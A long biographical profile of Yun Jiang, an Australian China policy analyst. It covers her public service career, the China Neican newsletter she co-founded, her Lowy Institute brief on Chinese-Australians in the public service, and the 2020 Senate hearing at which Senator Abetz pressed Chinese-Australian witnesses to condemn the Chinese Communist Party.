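# Yun Jiang: Australian China policy analyst and co-founder of China Neican

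## Education and eight years in the Australian public service

Yun Jiang is an Australian public policy specialist who writes about Australia's dealings with China and their effects on Chinese-Australians. She spent eight years in the Australian Public Service (APS), the permanent and politically neutral staff of the federal departments, and co-founded the policy newsletter China Neican in 2019. The Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney lists her as an adjunct fellow. She has argued at length that Australia wastes the China expertise of its Chinese-Australian citizens and treats too many questions about China as security threats.

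### From commerce to Treasury

Jiang did not set out to work on China or in government. In a 2020 *Career Spotlight* interview with Young Australians in International Affairs, she said she had arrived in Australia at 11 with English as her second language and got no special support at her high school. She was good at maths and science but, in her own judgement, terrible at writing, which ruled out the humanities and social sciences. She passed over science because she had heard that Australian scientists earn little. She chose commerce as the "compromise candidate" because it involved some maths and not too much writing.

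She planned to become an investment banker and get rich. The banks' conduct in the 2008 financial crisis put her off, as did talk of 100-hour working weeks, and finance was starting to bore her. She had become more interested in her international relations subjects, even though they involved the writing she thought she could not do. She applied for a few graduate jobs in the public service because she had heard that it offered a good work-life balance, and Treasury offered her a job. When she applied, she had never heard of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), could not have told Treasury from the Department of Finance, and did not know that ministers have their own staff, separate from the public servants.

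Jiang worked as a government analyst from 2012 to 2019, according to The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. She holds two master's degrees, in public policy and diplomacy, from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, according to Policy Forum's *Yun Jiang*.

### Three departments

Jiang worked in Treasury, PM&C and the Department of Defence, and the three do quite different things.

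Treasury's *Who we are* describes the department as the government's lead economic adviser. Treasury staff advise on the budget, tax, the financial system, foreign investment and international economic policy. They also help regulate foreign investment, under a system that lets the government refuse a foreign purchase it judges to be against the national interest.

PM&C advises the prime minister and coordinates policy that involves several departments. The Strategist's *Prime Minister and Cabinet should lead in countering economic coercion* describes this work as convening the departments, balancing their interests and making sure Cabinet receives integrated advice. Much of the job is therefore getting other departments to agree on policies they are responsible for.

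Defence administers the armed forces and advises the government on strategy. Its officials also manage relations with foreign militaries through visits, exchanges and regular talks, which is roughly what "military diplomacy" means in Jiang's biographies.

Jiang spent two years at PM&C and then four months at Defence, according to *Red flags*, an essay by the journalist Margaret Simons in The Monthly (Simons, 2024). Treasury, where she started, was her only other posting, so it accounts for more than five of her eight years in the public service.

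Young Australians in International Affairs' biography of Jiang lists her policy work as covering trade, the international economy, multilateral institutions, foreign investment, relations between the federal and state governments, and economic and military diplomacy. The Conversation adds critical infrastructure (assets such as power grids, ports and telecommunications networks). Treasury handles foreign investment and Defence handles military diplomacy, but the other subjects could fall under more than one of the three departments.

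In *Rejuvenating DFAT*, an article about the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Jiang (2022) later recalled that cables from Australia's overseas posts had shaped her policy advice, even on domestic issues, because she needed to know how other countries were likely to react. She also proposed a cross-agency taskforce on trade policy. She wanted it in Treasury rather than the foreign ministry because, she argued, the goal of trade is Australia's economic growth rather than better relations with other countries.

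This view of trade is typical of Treasury. A diplomat might answer that a large enough customer can refuse to buy anything unless relations are good. Many Australians understood China's behaviour in 2020 this way.

### Geoeconomics

Geoeconomics is the use of trade, investment and technology for strategic ends. Jiang worked on it in government, where she led a project on integrating economics and national security, and later as a researcher at the ANU.

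The Perth USAsia Centre (2023), a think tank, defines the term as "the application of economic instruments to advance geopolitical ends". Trade and investment can leave one country dependent on another, whose government can then exploit that dependence by threatening to cut off a market or a supply. This goes further than the old observation that a rich country can afford a bigger army. The term also covers the academic study of such methods, and the Australian Centre on China in the World, the ANU's China research centre, uses it in that sense.

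Many of the standard examples involve China. Roberts, Choer Moraes and Ferguson, in *Geoeconomics*, list the main charges commentators have made against it: that it lends money abroad to gain control of strategic infrastructure, that it coerces its neighbours with informal sanctions, and that it sets up international institutions to undermine existing ones. The first of these, the "debt trap" charge, is heavily disputed.

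A government might need a project to join economics to security because its departments judge the same decision by different criteria. If a Chinese state-owned company bids for an Australian electricity network, Treasury officials will look at the price, the effect on competition and the cost of turning capital away, while Defence officials will want to know who could switch off the power in a crisis. Both sets of questions are reasonable, but no formula converts the answers into a common measure. The Strategist's *Integrating Australia's security and economic policy cultures* proposed addressing this with a new unit inside PM&C, which would have a mandate to integrate policy across government as well as coordinate it. Jiang's biography has one line on her own project to join economics to security and does not mention results.

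The project did not settle the question. The United States Studies Centre's *What does ‘economic security’ mean to Australia in 2024?* found that the government had no agreed definition of "economic security", that officials often used the term interchangeably with "geoeconomics", and that no agency led the work. People still disagree about which agency should. The Strategist has argued for PM&C, while a review of the intelligence agencies urged a bigger effort led by Treasury, according to the centre's *Chinese coercion, Trump tariffs put heat on economic security*.

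*Economic tools for statecraft and national security*, an ANU paper that PM&C commissioned, accepted that some trade would shift away from China but warned that breaking economic ties would isolate Australia and make it significantly poorer.

### The turn in relations with China

Australia's relations with the People's Republic of China (PRC) deteriorated during Jiang's last years in government. In 2017 Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull introduced laws against foreign interference, which he described as conduct that is "covert, coercive or corrupt", and in 2018 Australia banned foreign donations to political parties. *Usual Suspects* (Jiang 2023) covers both measures. In August 2018 the government barred the Chinese company Huawei from the national 5G network. The lowest point, on Simons's account, began in April 2020, when Foreign Minister Marise Payne called for an international inquiry into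 the origins of COVID-19 without first gathering support from other countries. China then restricted Australian exports, including coal and wine; Roberts (2022) counts nine. The tone changed after Labor won the May 2022 election, beginning what the government calls stabilisation. The new foreign minister, Penny Wong, promised to "cooperate where we can, disagree where we must", and by the end of 2024 China had lifted nearly all of the restrictions.

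The sanctions also showed some of the limits of geoeconomic pressure, since some exporters could find other buyers. Roberts found that Australian industries adjusted best when their product was much the same whoever sold it, when world supply was tight, and when China was not the dominant importer.

### Neican, the internal digest

Jiang got to do surprisingly little analysis of China in government for someone with her background, or at least less than she wanted. To make up for some of this, she sent colleagues a weekly round-up of media articles on China called Neican (内参). The term means "internal reference", and in China it refers to a type of report that circulates among officials.

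She told Young Australians in International Affairs that she really enjoyed producing the digest. But it summarised other people's articles, with no room for the analysis and opinions she wanted to add. While at PM&C she also organised seminars and roundtables that brought her into regular contact with academics. Her biography credits her with significant contributions to "China literacy" in the public service, meaning enough knowledge of China's language, politics and society to inform policy, but gives no figures for how many people read the digest or what they did with it.

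### Why she left

In April 2020, some months after leaving the public service, Jiang said she had left partly because she wanted to take part critically in public debate without worrying about what her boss felt. She had also spent a lot of time writing talking points for other people, many of which she could not say she believed in. Almost everyone told her that her personality suited academia better. Out of habit from the job, she still refused to make predictions and stuck to words like "may" and "could".

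The restrictions on public servants come from the Public Service Act 1999, which requires them to uphold the service's values, including impartiality, at all times, even off duty. The thinking is that the same staff must serve whichever party wins the next election, so ministers and the public must be able to trust them.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Section 6* gives practical rules for this. Employees may generally comment in a private capacity if the comment is lawful and they make clear that the views are their own. They may not comment in a way that casts doubt on their ability to do their job impartially, and the guidance specifically mentions remarks about their own agency's policies. They must not criticise the government so harshly that they could no longer work for it professionally. An employee who wants to comment as a subject expert should tell a manager first if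 the comment might reflect on the agency or the job. The agency head can order the employee not to comment if the order is lawful and reasonable.

A policy adviser who wanted to publish her opinions on China every week could have written about Chinese history without much trouble, but writing about Australian policy on Chinese investment would have been harder.

Under the Commission's August 2017 guide, *Making public comment on social media*, criticising one's own agency would "almost always" count as a breach. Posting anonymously, after hours or with a disclaimer did not guarantee protection, and even a private email to one friend could break the rules.

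The High Court upheld the underlying law on 7 August 2019, the year Jiang left. The case concerned Michaela Banerji, whom the immigration department dismissed after she posted more than 9,000 tweets as @LaLegale, many of them critical of the department, its staff and government policy. She argued that the rules burdened the freedom of political communication that Australian courts find implied in the constitution. In *Comcare v Michaela Banerji* (2019), the judges unanimously disagreed. They held that an apolitical public service was a legitimate aim, that the rules were proportionate to it, and that the dismissal was therefore not unlawful.

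Jiang later gave an example of how the rules affect a person's speech. In October 2020, a senator at a parliamentary hearing pressed her to condemn the Chinese Communist Party. Jiang (2020) wrote in *Senator Abetz’s loyalty test* that if she had still been a public servant appearing in her official capacity, she could have replied that Australia's relationship with China rested on "strong economic and trade complementarities". This was the government's own line, and she asked readers to imagine the reaction if she had used it.

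She gave Simons a harsher account of her four months at Defence. She said she experienced racism there for the first time in her career, when people at meetings asked whether she had the right security clearance but did not ask her white colleagues. She had gained her clearance when she joined PM&C and still held it in 2024, and she said the clearance had nothing to do with her departure. She also said someone at Defence told her she could not criticise government policy or the Trump administration, even in private conversation. She said she knew this was wrong because public servants keep their freedom of speech in private.

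Was she right about the rule? Mostly, I think the written guidance supports her, but less cleanly than she suggests.

The 2017 guide does not ban private criticism, and it says comment on other countries' politics is usually acceptable. It also counts a remark to one person as public comment if the remark gets out, and it tells staff who deal with other countries day to day to think carefully before commenting on international affairs. A blanket ban goes well beyond that text, though a nervous manager could have read one into it. Later guidance, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Social media*, is closer to Jiang's position and treats private emails and messages as, on the face of it, low risk.

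Jiang does not mention the racism at Defence in the 2020 interview. The two accounts are compatible, since she had said that wanting to speak freely was only one of her reasons, and an interview offering career advice was an unlikely place to raise the other. Both accounts rely on her word, and Simons's essay includes no reply from the department.

Jiang left without another job lined up and started China Neican the next day. She then took a geoeconomics research post at the ANU, which meant a significant pay cut. She said she could manage this because she had no mortgage or dependents.

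## China Neican and the China Story blog

Jiang left the public service in 2019 with no set plan beyond spending time on things she was passionate about. Adam Ni suggested that they start a newsletter together. She told Young Australians in International Affairs that they first thought of it as a place to "rant about China" and did not expect many readers. They took the name from the digest she used to send her colleagues.

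Ni's background was a lot like Jiang's. In *About Me*, he lists a commerce degree, a master's in international law and diplomacy from the ANU, and a spell as a policy adviser to the Australian government. But he had specialised in China's armed forces, studying their modernisation, strategy and relationship with the Communist Party at the ANU from 2017 and then at Macquarie University in Sydney. He was a visiting scholar in Taipei in November and December 2019, so the two editors probably spent the newsletter's first weeks in different countries.

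Jiang thought two people was a good number. They could try things and drop whatever didn't work, and each could keep the other accountable.

### The Wang Liqiang case

China Neican had just started when Australian media reported, in late November 2019, that a Chinese intelligence operative, Wang Liqiang, had defected and was seeking asylum in Australia. Wang said he had been involved in kidnappings in Hong Kong in 2015, in infiltrating student organisations there, and in information operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

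Two days after the story broke, Jiang and Ni published a sceptical analysis. They argued that the available evidence did not support many of Wang's claims and that some were untrue. They also said they were being cautious because Wang and his family might be in danger. The China Project's *A defected Chinese spy's sketchy story* (2019) cited their doubts on 25 November.

Jiang was presumably referring to this the following April when she said that Neican had influenced parts of Australia's China debate within a week. Two years after the case, she and Ni gave a gloomier assessment on The China Story. They wrote that their scepticism had brought them national media attention, but that the "thrilling spy drama" had drowned out the sceptics and confirmed most people's belief that China was an imminent threat.

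The Strategist's *Analysing Wang Liqiang’s claims about China’s military networks* (2019) argued that some sceptics had misunderstood Wang's role, since he had never claimed to be a professional intelligence officer and China's agencies widely use amateurs and go-betweens, known as "cutouts". Jiang and Ni replied in 2021 that a cutout was unlikely to have had access to so much intelligence, and that the television programme *60 Minutes* had plainly called him a spy. Their first point is fair, but the second is a criticism of the programme rather than of Wang.

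Taiwanese authorities had meanwhile investigated a Hong Kong company chairman and his wife, whom Wang accused of spying. In November 2021 it emerged that the couple would not face charges over the spying allegations, for lack of evidence. This is consistent with the sceptics' view, but it doesn't show that Wang made the story up, since prosecutors can also fail to prove a true allegation.

### A week's work

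Jiang described the newsletter's weekly routine in the April 2020 interview. During the week she scanned news articles, analysis and reports for possible topics. She and Ni picked the ones they thought policymakers would find interesting or relevant. Her years in government helped because she knew what policymakers cared about. On Sunday they each spent a few hours writing, and they sent the newsletter that evening.

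When something important happened on a subject Jiang knew well and she had "something burning to say", she wrote a separate post without waiting for Sunday. She also edited other people's articles, talked to journalists and promoted the newsletter. The pair organised two events in 2019.

The issue of 19 April 2020, in The China Story's *Neican* (2020), shows the format. It has four numbered items of a few paragraphs each, followed by a short list of oddities headed "Chinoiserie". The first item reports that China's economy had shrunk by 6.8 per cent in a year, the first such fall since 1976. The last covers the arrest of 15 pro-democracy activists in Hong Kong. One listed oddity is that Wuhan's revised COVID-19 death toll was exactly 50 per cent higher than the old one. The editors joked that, unlike real *neican*, their "(occasionally coherent) thoughts" were open to anyone.

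In the second item, Jiang and Ni asked why Chinese diplomats had become so combative, a style known as "Wolf Warrior" diplomacy. They began with the explanation in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that China had grown stronger and a declining West resented it. They agreed that China's growing power was part of the reason, then added two domestic causes. Xi Jinping had promised that China would win respect abroad, which put officials under pressure to hit back at criticism. Public debate in China had also become more nationalistic, so a government that looked weak would face a backlash at home. They admitted that the evidence linking popular nationalism to foreign policy was unclear. They concluded that the new tone was damaging China's reputation but did not signal a fundamental change in its foreign policy.

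In the same issue they discussed an open letter that blamed the Communist Party for endangering the world during the pandemic. They agreed with much of it and called the party one of the greatest abusers of human rights in the 20th and 21st centuries, but the letter's confrontational approach worried them. They argued that the regime was unlikely to fall soon, and that treating it only as an existential threat could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The passage they quoted does not call for the party's overthrow, so they were partly answering a stronger position than the one they quoted.

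### How the organisations fit together

Biographies of Jiang from this period give her several titles at once.

The China Policy Centre was an independent, non-profit research organisation in Canberra. Ni, who was a director alongside Jiang, says it worked to inform public discussion and policy debate on China. The newsletter was the centre's main product, but it also made a submission to a Senate inquiry on foreign investment.

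The ANU's Australian Centre on China in the World began publishing under the name The China Story in 2012 and also produced an annual yearbook. In April 2020 it joined with the China Policy Centre to launch the China Story blog, with Jiang and Ni as editors. Jiang called the blog "the next evolution" of the newsletter, but the newsletter continued as the blog's weekly column and kept its own website. The blog had many authors and covered a wider range of topics than the newsletter. Its posts that April included one on Australia's economic dependence on China and another on how racist abuse during the pandemic echoed the anti-Chinese campaigns of the 19th century.

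Her research post at the ANU was a separate job. As a senior research officer in geoeconomics, she brought together academics, officials and businesses to discuss education, technology, research, cyber security and investment. The work was similar to the project on economics and security she had led in government. According to Policy Forum, the post was in the Australian Centre on China in the World, the blog's other parent organisation. Ni also became a senior research officer at the ANU in March 2020. China Neican had started without university backing, but within about five months both its editors held ANU posts.

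They also wrote for American outlets. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, published their article on the December 2019 Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where China's leaders set economic policy for the coming year. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists Jiang as a contributor.

### Whom the blog was for

Jiang wanted the blog to publish people who were seldom heard in foreign policy and national security, including women, Asian-Australians and young people. She and Ni approached possible contributors themselves and worked through the edits with them. They also told contributors how readers had responded, feedback that a student or junior analyst would seldom get elsewhere.

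Without a count of the blog's contributors, it is hard to say how well this worked, but the subjects it covered fit the aim. Besides the post on pandemic racism, The China Story published one on how the teaching of Chinese in Australian schools had become politically controversial.

### China's draft rules on algorithms

In late August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products an app shows each user. The China Story's *Neican* led with them that week. Jiang probably wrote the issue alone, since it uses "I" throughout and is not in The China Story's list of Ni's issues. That list has nothing between late June and November 2021, so she seems to have written most of the issues in that period, although Ni was still contributing translations.

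She picked out these provisions:

- Platforms could not use algorithms that made users addicted or led them to spend large amounts of money.
- Users could turn off personalised recommendations and delete the keywords behind them.
- Platforms could not use algorithms to charge customers different prices without good reason.
- Ride-hailing and delivery companies had to respect workers' rights in the algorithms that managed their drivers.
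- Home pages, lists of popular searches and top content had to reflect "mainstream values".
- The government would assess any algorithm capable of "social mobilisation", meaning one that could help people organise.

Jiang first compared the consumer protections with demands from critics of Facebook and YouTube in the West. Those critics complained that users could not see how recommendations worked and had trouble opting out, and YouTube's recommendations had sometimes led people towards neo-Nazi videos. Most governments had done little so far. In the United States, a bill on the subject had returned to the Senate only that June. Jiang wrote that China was therefore an early mover, which might give it more say over global rules.

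She then turned to the political provisions, which she thought might matter most to the Chinese government, and explained the official terms. "Mainstream values" usually means values acceptable to the government, and spreading "positive energy" usually means removing severe criticism of government and society. She called this requirement "concerning" for people in liberal democracies, but added that no algorithm is neutral and that democracies still had to work out how to stop theirs from encouraging Nazism or spreading disinformation.

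The comparison is a good argument for regulating algorithms, but it is less useful for deciding who should choose the content. A government can require platforms to let users turn off the algorithm without telling platforms what to put on the home page.

Jiang did not discuss how the draft's provisions interact. Someone who turns off personalised recommendations sees more of the content shown to everyone, such as the home page and the list of popular searches, where the draft required official values. Opting out could therefore free users from the company's profiling but show them more of what the state prefers.

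The regulator and three other agencies issued the final version of the rules at the end of 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. It kept the opt-out, the limits on price discrimination, the protections for workers and the requirement on mainstream values. China finished before the European Union, whose Digital Services Act became law in October 2022 and makes the largest platforms offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. But the European Commission had proposed this first, in December 2020, some months before the Chinese draft.

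The rest of the issue covered other ways the state was tightening control over daily life. New rules on celebrity "fan circles" abolished popularity rankings and made talent agencies answerable for the behaviour of approved fan clubs. Jiang explained that this suited the regulator because agencies would have to guess where the "shifting red line" was and would err on the side of caution, much as platforms do when they censor posts. She also noted, in an allusion to Xi, that one celebrity's fan club faced no such limits. Other items covered a new school textbook on Xi's political thought and a rule limiting children to three hours of online gaming a week.

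The last item was about a court ruling that the "996" schedule, 9am to 9pm six days a week, broke labour law. Jiang wrote that everyone had always known this, but that she was "cautiously optimistic" that the government might now start enforcing the law.

### The range of the newsletter

Other issues from 2021 are collected on The China Story. One from June explained the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which took effect the day it passed and gave the government a legal basis for punishing people and organisations involved in foreign sanctions against China. Another described the launch of China's new emissions trading scheme as important mainly for its symbolism. China was then producing 28 per cent of the world's carbon emissions.

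After the Chinese government began allowing couples to have three children, the newsletter looked at the incentives for doing so and noted that the government used nationalist language to present having children as a matter of the nation's development. Another issue covered both privacy and "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for reducing inequality. Jiang wrote about data security again in a 2023 article.

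She and Ni also analysed the resolution on party history, 37,000 Chinese characters long, that the Communist Party adopted in November 2021. On The China Story, they calculated that 67 per cent of the words assessing the different periods of that history covered Xi's. They also produced a side-by-side Chinese and English text of the communiqué from the meeting that adopted the resolution. A few days later, after an online summit between Xi and US President Joe Biden, the newsletter included a joke glossary of diplomatic language from the Chinese internet, in which "exchanged views" means that each side stated its own views and they reached no agreement.

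The newsletter also covered esports, fashion photography and kiwifruit, although it was written for policymakers. The issue of 10 November 2021 justifies this range by arguing that looking at China purely as a geopolitical problem hides what is going on inside the country, including its social movements, and makes it easy to see Chinese people as a threat instead of as individuals.

Jiang sometimes marked an opinion as hers alone, as when she began an item on a speech by the former prime minister Paul Keating with "Yun here". She agreed with much of his criticism of Australian foreign policy, but thought him too optimistic about where China was heading at home, given its crackdown on feminists, labour activists and others. She also rejected his view that Taiwan was an internal Chinese matter, and complained that the debate had left out what people in Taiwan wanted.

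She had also become somewhat more willing to make predictions. The 1 December 2021 issue discussed China's decision to downgrade relations with Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese", although most countries insist on "Taipei". It said further economic and diplomatic action was likely, partly as a warning to other countries. China was blocking Lithuanian goods within weeks.

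### Readership

Jiang said in 2020 that neither she nor Ni had expected Neican to become "so big" so quickly, but she gave no subscriber numbers. Most of the evidence of its reach concerns journalists' use of Jiang as a commentator. The Conversation lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, the BBC and the Washington Post among the outlets that have quoted her. In November 2021 she discussed Keating's speech on Q&A, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's panel programme.

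All this shows that the media found her useful, but it gives little indication of whether the policymakers for whom she and Ni chose their topics did too. Her appearance at the Senate hearing in October 2020 comes closest to evidence that they did.

### When she stopped editing

Jiang most likely stopped editing China Neican between December 2021 and March 2022. The last issue on the China Story blog under her name or Ni's is dated 1 December 2021, although later issues may have appeared on the newsletter's own website. By 15 March 2022 she was publishing as the AIIA China Matters Fellow, a two-year post for China specialists, according to a list of her work kept by China Matters, one of the two organisations behind the fellowship.

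The Australian Institute of International Affairs introduced her as the newsletter's former editor and a current managing editor of the blog. She later gave up the blog while still holding the fellowship. The Australia-China Relations Institute describes her as the current fellow and lists the blog, the China Policy Centre and the ANU post as past roles. The Lowy Institute also lists the newsletter, the blog and the research job as past roles.

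None of these organisations gives a reason. The obvious guess is the fellowship, which required her to write research reports and regular opinion pieces and would have left less time for a weekly newsletter. The China Story closed in 2025.

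## The case for Chinese-Australians in China policy

Jiang thinks the Australian government needs more officials who understand China. She argues that many Chinese-Australians already understand it, but that the public service hires too few of them and doesn't make good use of those it has. She made this case most fully in *Chinese-Australians in the Australian Public Service*, an April 2021 policy brief for the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney.

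In her view, almost every government decision now has a China angle, even in departments such as education and communications. Handling this takes more than basic Mandarin. Without wider China literacy, officials are likely to misread the Chinese government statements they see in translation.

Recruiting people who already know Chinese and are familiar with the culture would be quicker than teaching more Australians the language or training existing officials, both of which would be expensive and might take decades. Jiang accepts that some Chinese-Australians have little interest in China, and that 59 per cent of those reporting Chinese ancestry were born outside the mainland, in places such as Australia, Malaysia and Hong Kong. She claims only that Chinese-Australians are more likely than other Australians to know the language and culture.

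The brief also argues that the public service should reflect the public it serves. Hiring for this reason can favour different people than hiring for China expertise. An Australian-born accountant who has Chinese grandparents but speaks no Chinese would make the service more representative, while a fluent Mandarin speaker of Irish descent would add to its expertise.

### How large the gap is

Jiang's main comparison is between the 5.6 per cent of Australians who reported Chinese heritage and the 2.6 per cent of APS staff who counted as having it in December 2019. The first figure covers anyone who reports Chinese ancestry, however long ago their family migrated, while the second covers only staff who were born in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, or whose first language is Chinese. An official born in Sydney to Chinese parents who spoke English to her would count only in the first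 figure.

Jiang says in the brief that the APS definition may significantly undercount Chinese-Australians. As a closer comparison, she suggests the 3.7 per cent of Australians who spoke Mandarin or Cantonese at home in 2016, which cuts the gap from 3 percentage points to 1.1. The comparison is still rough because the 3.7 per cent includes children and international students, who mostly aren't eligible for public service jobs, but leaves out people who grew up speaking Chinese and now speak English at home.

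The gap varies a lot by type of job and by rank:

| Group of APS staff, 2019 | Share with Chinese heritage (APS definition) |
|---|---|
| Information and communications technology | 5.5% |
| Accounting and finance | 4.7% |
| All staff | 2.6% |
| New recruits | 2.3% |
| Strategic policy | 2.2% |
| Assistant secretaries | 1% |
| First assistant secretaries | 0.3% |

New recruits were less representative of the population than existing staff, which suggests that the workforce was not simply slow to catch up with migration. Only Treasury and the trade agency Austrade had a higher share than the general population.

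The shortage of Chinese-Australians is hardest to explain at senior levels. Only two of the 577 first assistant secretaries, who sit two ranks below the head of a department, had Chinese heritage. Officials at that level are older, and Australia had fewer Chinese speakers when they started work. But 2.1 per cent of Australians already spoke Mandarin or Cantonese at home in 2001, and the same share of 577 would be 12 people.

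The foreign affairs department had 47 diplomats with a current, tested professional level of Mandarin or Cantonese, about 1.2 per cent of the total.

### What officials told her

Jiang interviewed 23 people from five departments in 2020 and quoted them anonymously. With so few interviewees and no comparison group of other staff, the interviews can reveal problems but can't show how common they are.

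Few departments seemed to seek out Chinese-Australian applicants, and one interviewee said that officials who tried were "punished with suspicion" and a lot of paperwork. Jiang thought that Chinese-Australians might not apply because they saw so few people like themselves in senior posts, but she lacked the recruitment data to test this, and at least one department had resisted efforts to collect it.

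Many policy jobs require a security clearance, and officials check an applicant's background and contacts before granting one. The target was 90 business days for a secret clearance and 125 for top secret, though some applicants reportedly waited more than two years. Having relatives in China or having spent time there can complicate the checks, and Jiang cites "some evidence" that Chinese-Australians may wait six months longer than others.

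She found little public Australian data on clearances, so she used figures from the United States, where authorities refused 61 per cent of applicants with connections to China and 34 per cent of those with connections to other countries between 2010 and 2019. These figures are weaker support than they appear, because connections to China are not the same as Chinese heritage and the figures don't show whether the refusals were justified.

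Some interviewees said that even people with a security clearance could be kept off sensitive work. One believed managers had kept them off China work because of a perceived conflict of interest. Another thought the service would never put someone with a Chinese name on national security work because it was "just too risky". These are beliefs about managers' motives, and the brief does not include managers' accounts.

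The last cause affects specialists of any background. The service prefers generalists who can prepare a brief quickly, and it tends to value writing talking points and arranging ministerial visits over analysis. Several interviewees with good Chinese said they had never used it at work.

### Her recommendations

Jiang made six recommendations to the government:

- Collect and publish better data on staff from different backgrounds, by rank, agency and type of job, and on recruitment and promotion.
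- Match people to jobs by their skills and experience instead of generic criteria for each rank, and open more posts, including diplomatic postings, to outside applicants.
- Recruit actively in culturally and linguistically diverse communities, for example by sending Chinese-Australian officials to speak to students, and adapt schemes that have helped women advance.
- Reward knowledge of particular countries in performance reviews, offer training in it beyond the Asia teams, and keep a database of staff skills.
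- Set up a network of officials interested in China, with links to academics and think tanks, where members can speak outside their department's official view.
- Review security clearances to take account of the talent lost, and make departments spell out when a cleared Chinese-Australian may work on China.

Most of these measures would be fairly cheap, and several would help China specialists of any ancestry. The service had dropped questions on ethnic diversity from its 2020 staff survey, as Jiang complained in The China Story's *Australia is failing to recognise an urgent need*. By 2023 the survey was collecting data on cultural background.

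### The Senate hearing

On 14 October 2020, six months before the brief came out, Jiang appeared before a Senate committee examining the problems of diaspora communities, including what kept them from taking a full part in Australian democracy. Two other Chinese-Australians appeared with her: Osmond Chiu, a research fellow at the think tank Per Capita, and Wesa Chau, who was running for deputy lord mayor of Melbourne.

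Jiang had come to talk about foreign interference laws and the shortage of Chinese-Australians in policymaking. In an opening statement that the senators received beforehand, she described a "toxic environment" for Chinese-Australians in public debate. She said some stayed silent because they did not want people constantly questioning their loyalty, and that it was unfair to force them to take positions, such as criticising Beijing, when nobody asked other Australians to do so. She also told the senators China was "one of the top violators of human rights in the world".

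Senator Eric Abetz, of the governing Liberal Party, started with Chiu, whose submission was about how few Asian-Australians there were in politics. Abetz told him that Chiu seemed to think Australian politics was "too white", according to the South China Morning Post's *Senator insists Chinese-Australians condemn CCP at inquiry on diaspora issues, sparking backlash*. Abetz then asked all three witnesses whether they would "unconditionally condemn the Chinese Communist Party dictatorship".

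Ian Cunliffe, a lawyer and former senior public servant who was highly critical of Abetz, quoted the exchange at length in *Abetz fearlessly proclaims he is not a Fascist by birth*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Jiang, who answered first, condemned the "grievous human rights abuses" of the Chinese government and the party, but repeated that it was unfair to force all Chinese-Australians to take a position. Chiu said he did not support the party but saw no use in a "political game of denouncements". Abetz called this a "limp statement", given that the regime harvested organs by force and held a million Uyghurs in camps.

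Chau asked Abetz whether anyone had demanded his loyalty because he was born in Germany. "Oh, absolutely!" Abetz replied. He described the online abuse he received and added that he had no trouble condemning the Nazis. Senator Concetta Fierravanti-Wells then told Chau to read the constitution. She also told the three Chinese-Australian witnesses, who had volunteered to give evidence to parliament, that Chinese-Australians had an "overwhelming under-desire" to take part in politics.

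Two days later Jiang called the questioning "some sort of loyalty test" in Pearls and Irritations' *Why are the loyalties of Chinese-Australians questioned constantly in the public arena?* (2020). She later compared it to Communist Party campaigns, including the Cultural Revolution, in which people had to declare their views in public. The committee made a similar demand but did not punish the witnesses for declining. Jiang also criticised the committee's Labor chair, Kimberley Kitching, for failing to step in.

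### Abetz's defence and the reaction

Abetz refused to apologise and gave his fullest defence in The New Daily's *Petition with 25,000 signatures calling on Prime Minister to condemn Eric Abetz* (2020). He said he had asked the witnesses to condemn a dictatorship, which he clearly distinguished from the Chinese people. He agreed that he had asked nobody else the question, but said that other witnesses of Chinese ethnicity were among those he had not asked. He said he had singled out these three because they "presented as China experts".

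That description fits Jiang but not really Chiu, whose subject was Australian politics, or Chau, who was there to talk about participation and civic education. It is also unclear which other witnesses Abetz meant. The committee held further hearings in November, after the public outcry, and his restraint at those would be weak evidence of his motives in October.

Some critics of the Communist Party also supported Abetz. The Australian Values Alliance's *Urgent call to support Senator Abetz as he confronts a totalitarian regime*, a petition in English and Chinese, gained 1,303 supporters. It argued that the three witnesses did not speak for all Chinese-Australians, and that condemning the party could not be racist because the Chinese people were its main victims. It also said that the witnesses had held back out of fear, and that this showed how far the party had infiltrated Australia.

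The first two points are reasonable, though the witnesses objected to who had to answer the question. The third undermines Abetz's case. If the witnesses were afraid of the party, their reluctance did not show that they sympathised with it, and pressing them in public could have put their relatives at risk. Jiang made much the same point about Abetz, who had himself said that Chinese-Australians feared reprisals against family in China.

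Natasha Kassam and Darren Lim, writing for the Lowy Institute, noted that the government's own ministers had said only that they were "gravely concerned" about Hong Kong and Xinjiang. They argued that loyalty tests supported Beijing's claim that other countries would never fully accept ethnic Chinese people. Such tests could also alienate the communities whose help ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, needs to find the few people who do pose a threat. The Centre for Independent Studies' *When personal becomes geopolitical* agreed, but stressed that Chinese-Australians faced pressure from both sides. Some could not criticise the Chinese Communist Party without facing harassment, while others kept quiet to avoid looking like sympathisers.

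Prime Minister Scott Morrison did not criticise Abetz directly. He said the only pledge a citizen should take was the citizenship pledge, and his spokesman later said this "contradicted" Abetz's approach, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australian PM criticised for not directly condemning Senator*. Malcolm Turnbull, a former Liberal prime minister, called the comments "disgraceful" and said Abetz should apologise to Chiu, according to GetUp's *Thousands call on Scott Morrison to denounce Eric Abetz's "disgraceful" comments* (2020). Petitions asking Morrison to condemn Abetz gathered more than 25,000 signatures. More than 130 people, about a third of them Chinese-Australians, signed an open letter.

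Wanning Sun, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, was due to give evidence to the same inquiry, which had set out to learn what discouraged people like her from taking part. She withdrew, saying she had no intention of putting herself on trial.

### Scientists

In *Undue suspicion of Chinese Australian scientists slows progress*, Jiang (2023) extended the argument to universities. Up to 15 per cent of Australia's engineering and IT academics were born in China, more than in any other foreign country. People from China received 16 per cent of the visas in a scheme to attract the world's "brightest minds". Yet in 2020 a minister vetoed, without giving reasons, several research grants that experts had recommended. One university indicated that some of them involved work with China.

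Jiang thought critics of joint research wrongly assumed that China's gain must be Australia's loss and that technology flowed only from Australia to China. China accounted for about 25 per cent of the world's research spending and Australia for 1 per cent, so Australia had plenty to learn. The argument is persuasive for most research but less so for military technology, where a government may reasonably care which side gains more.

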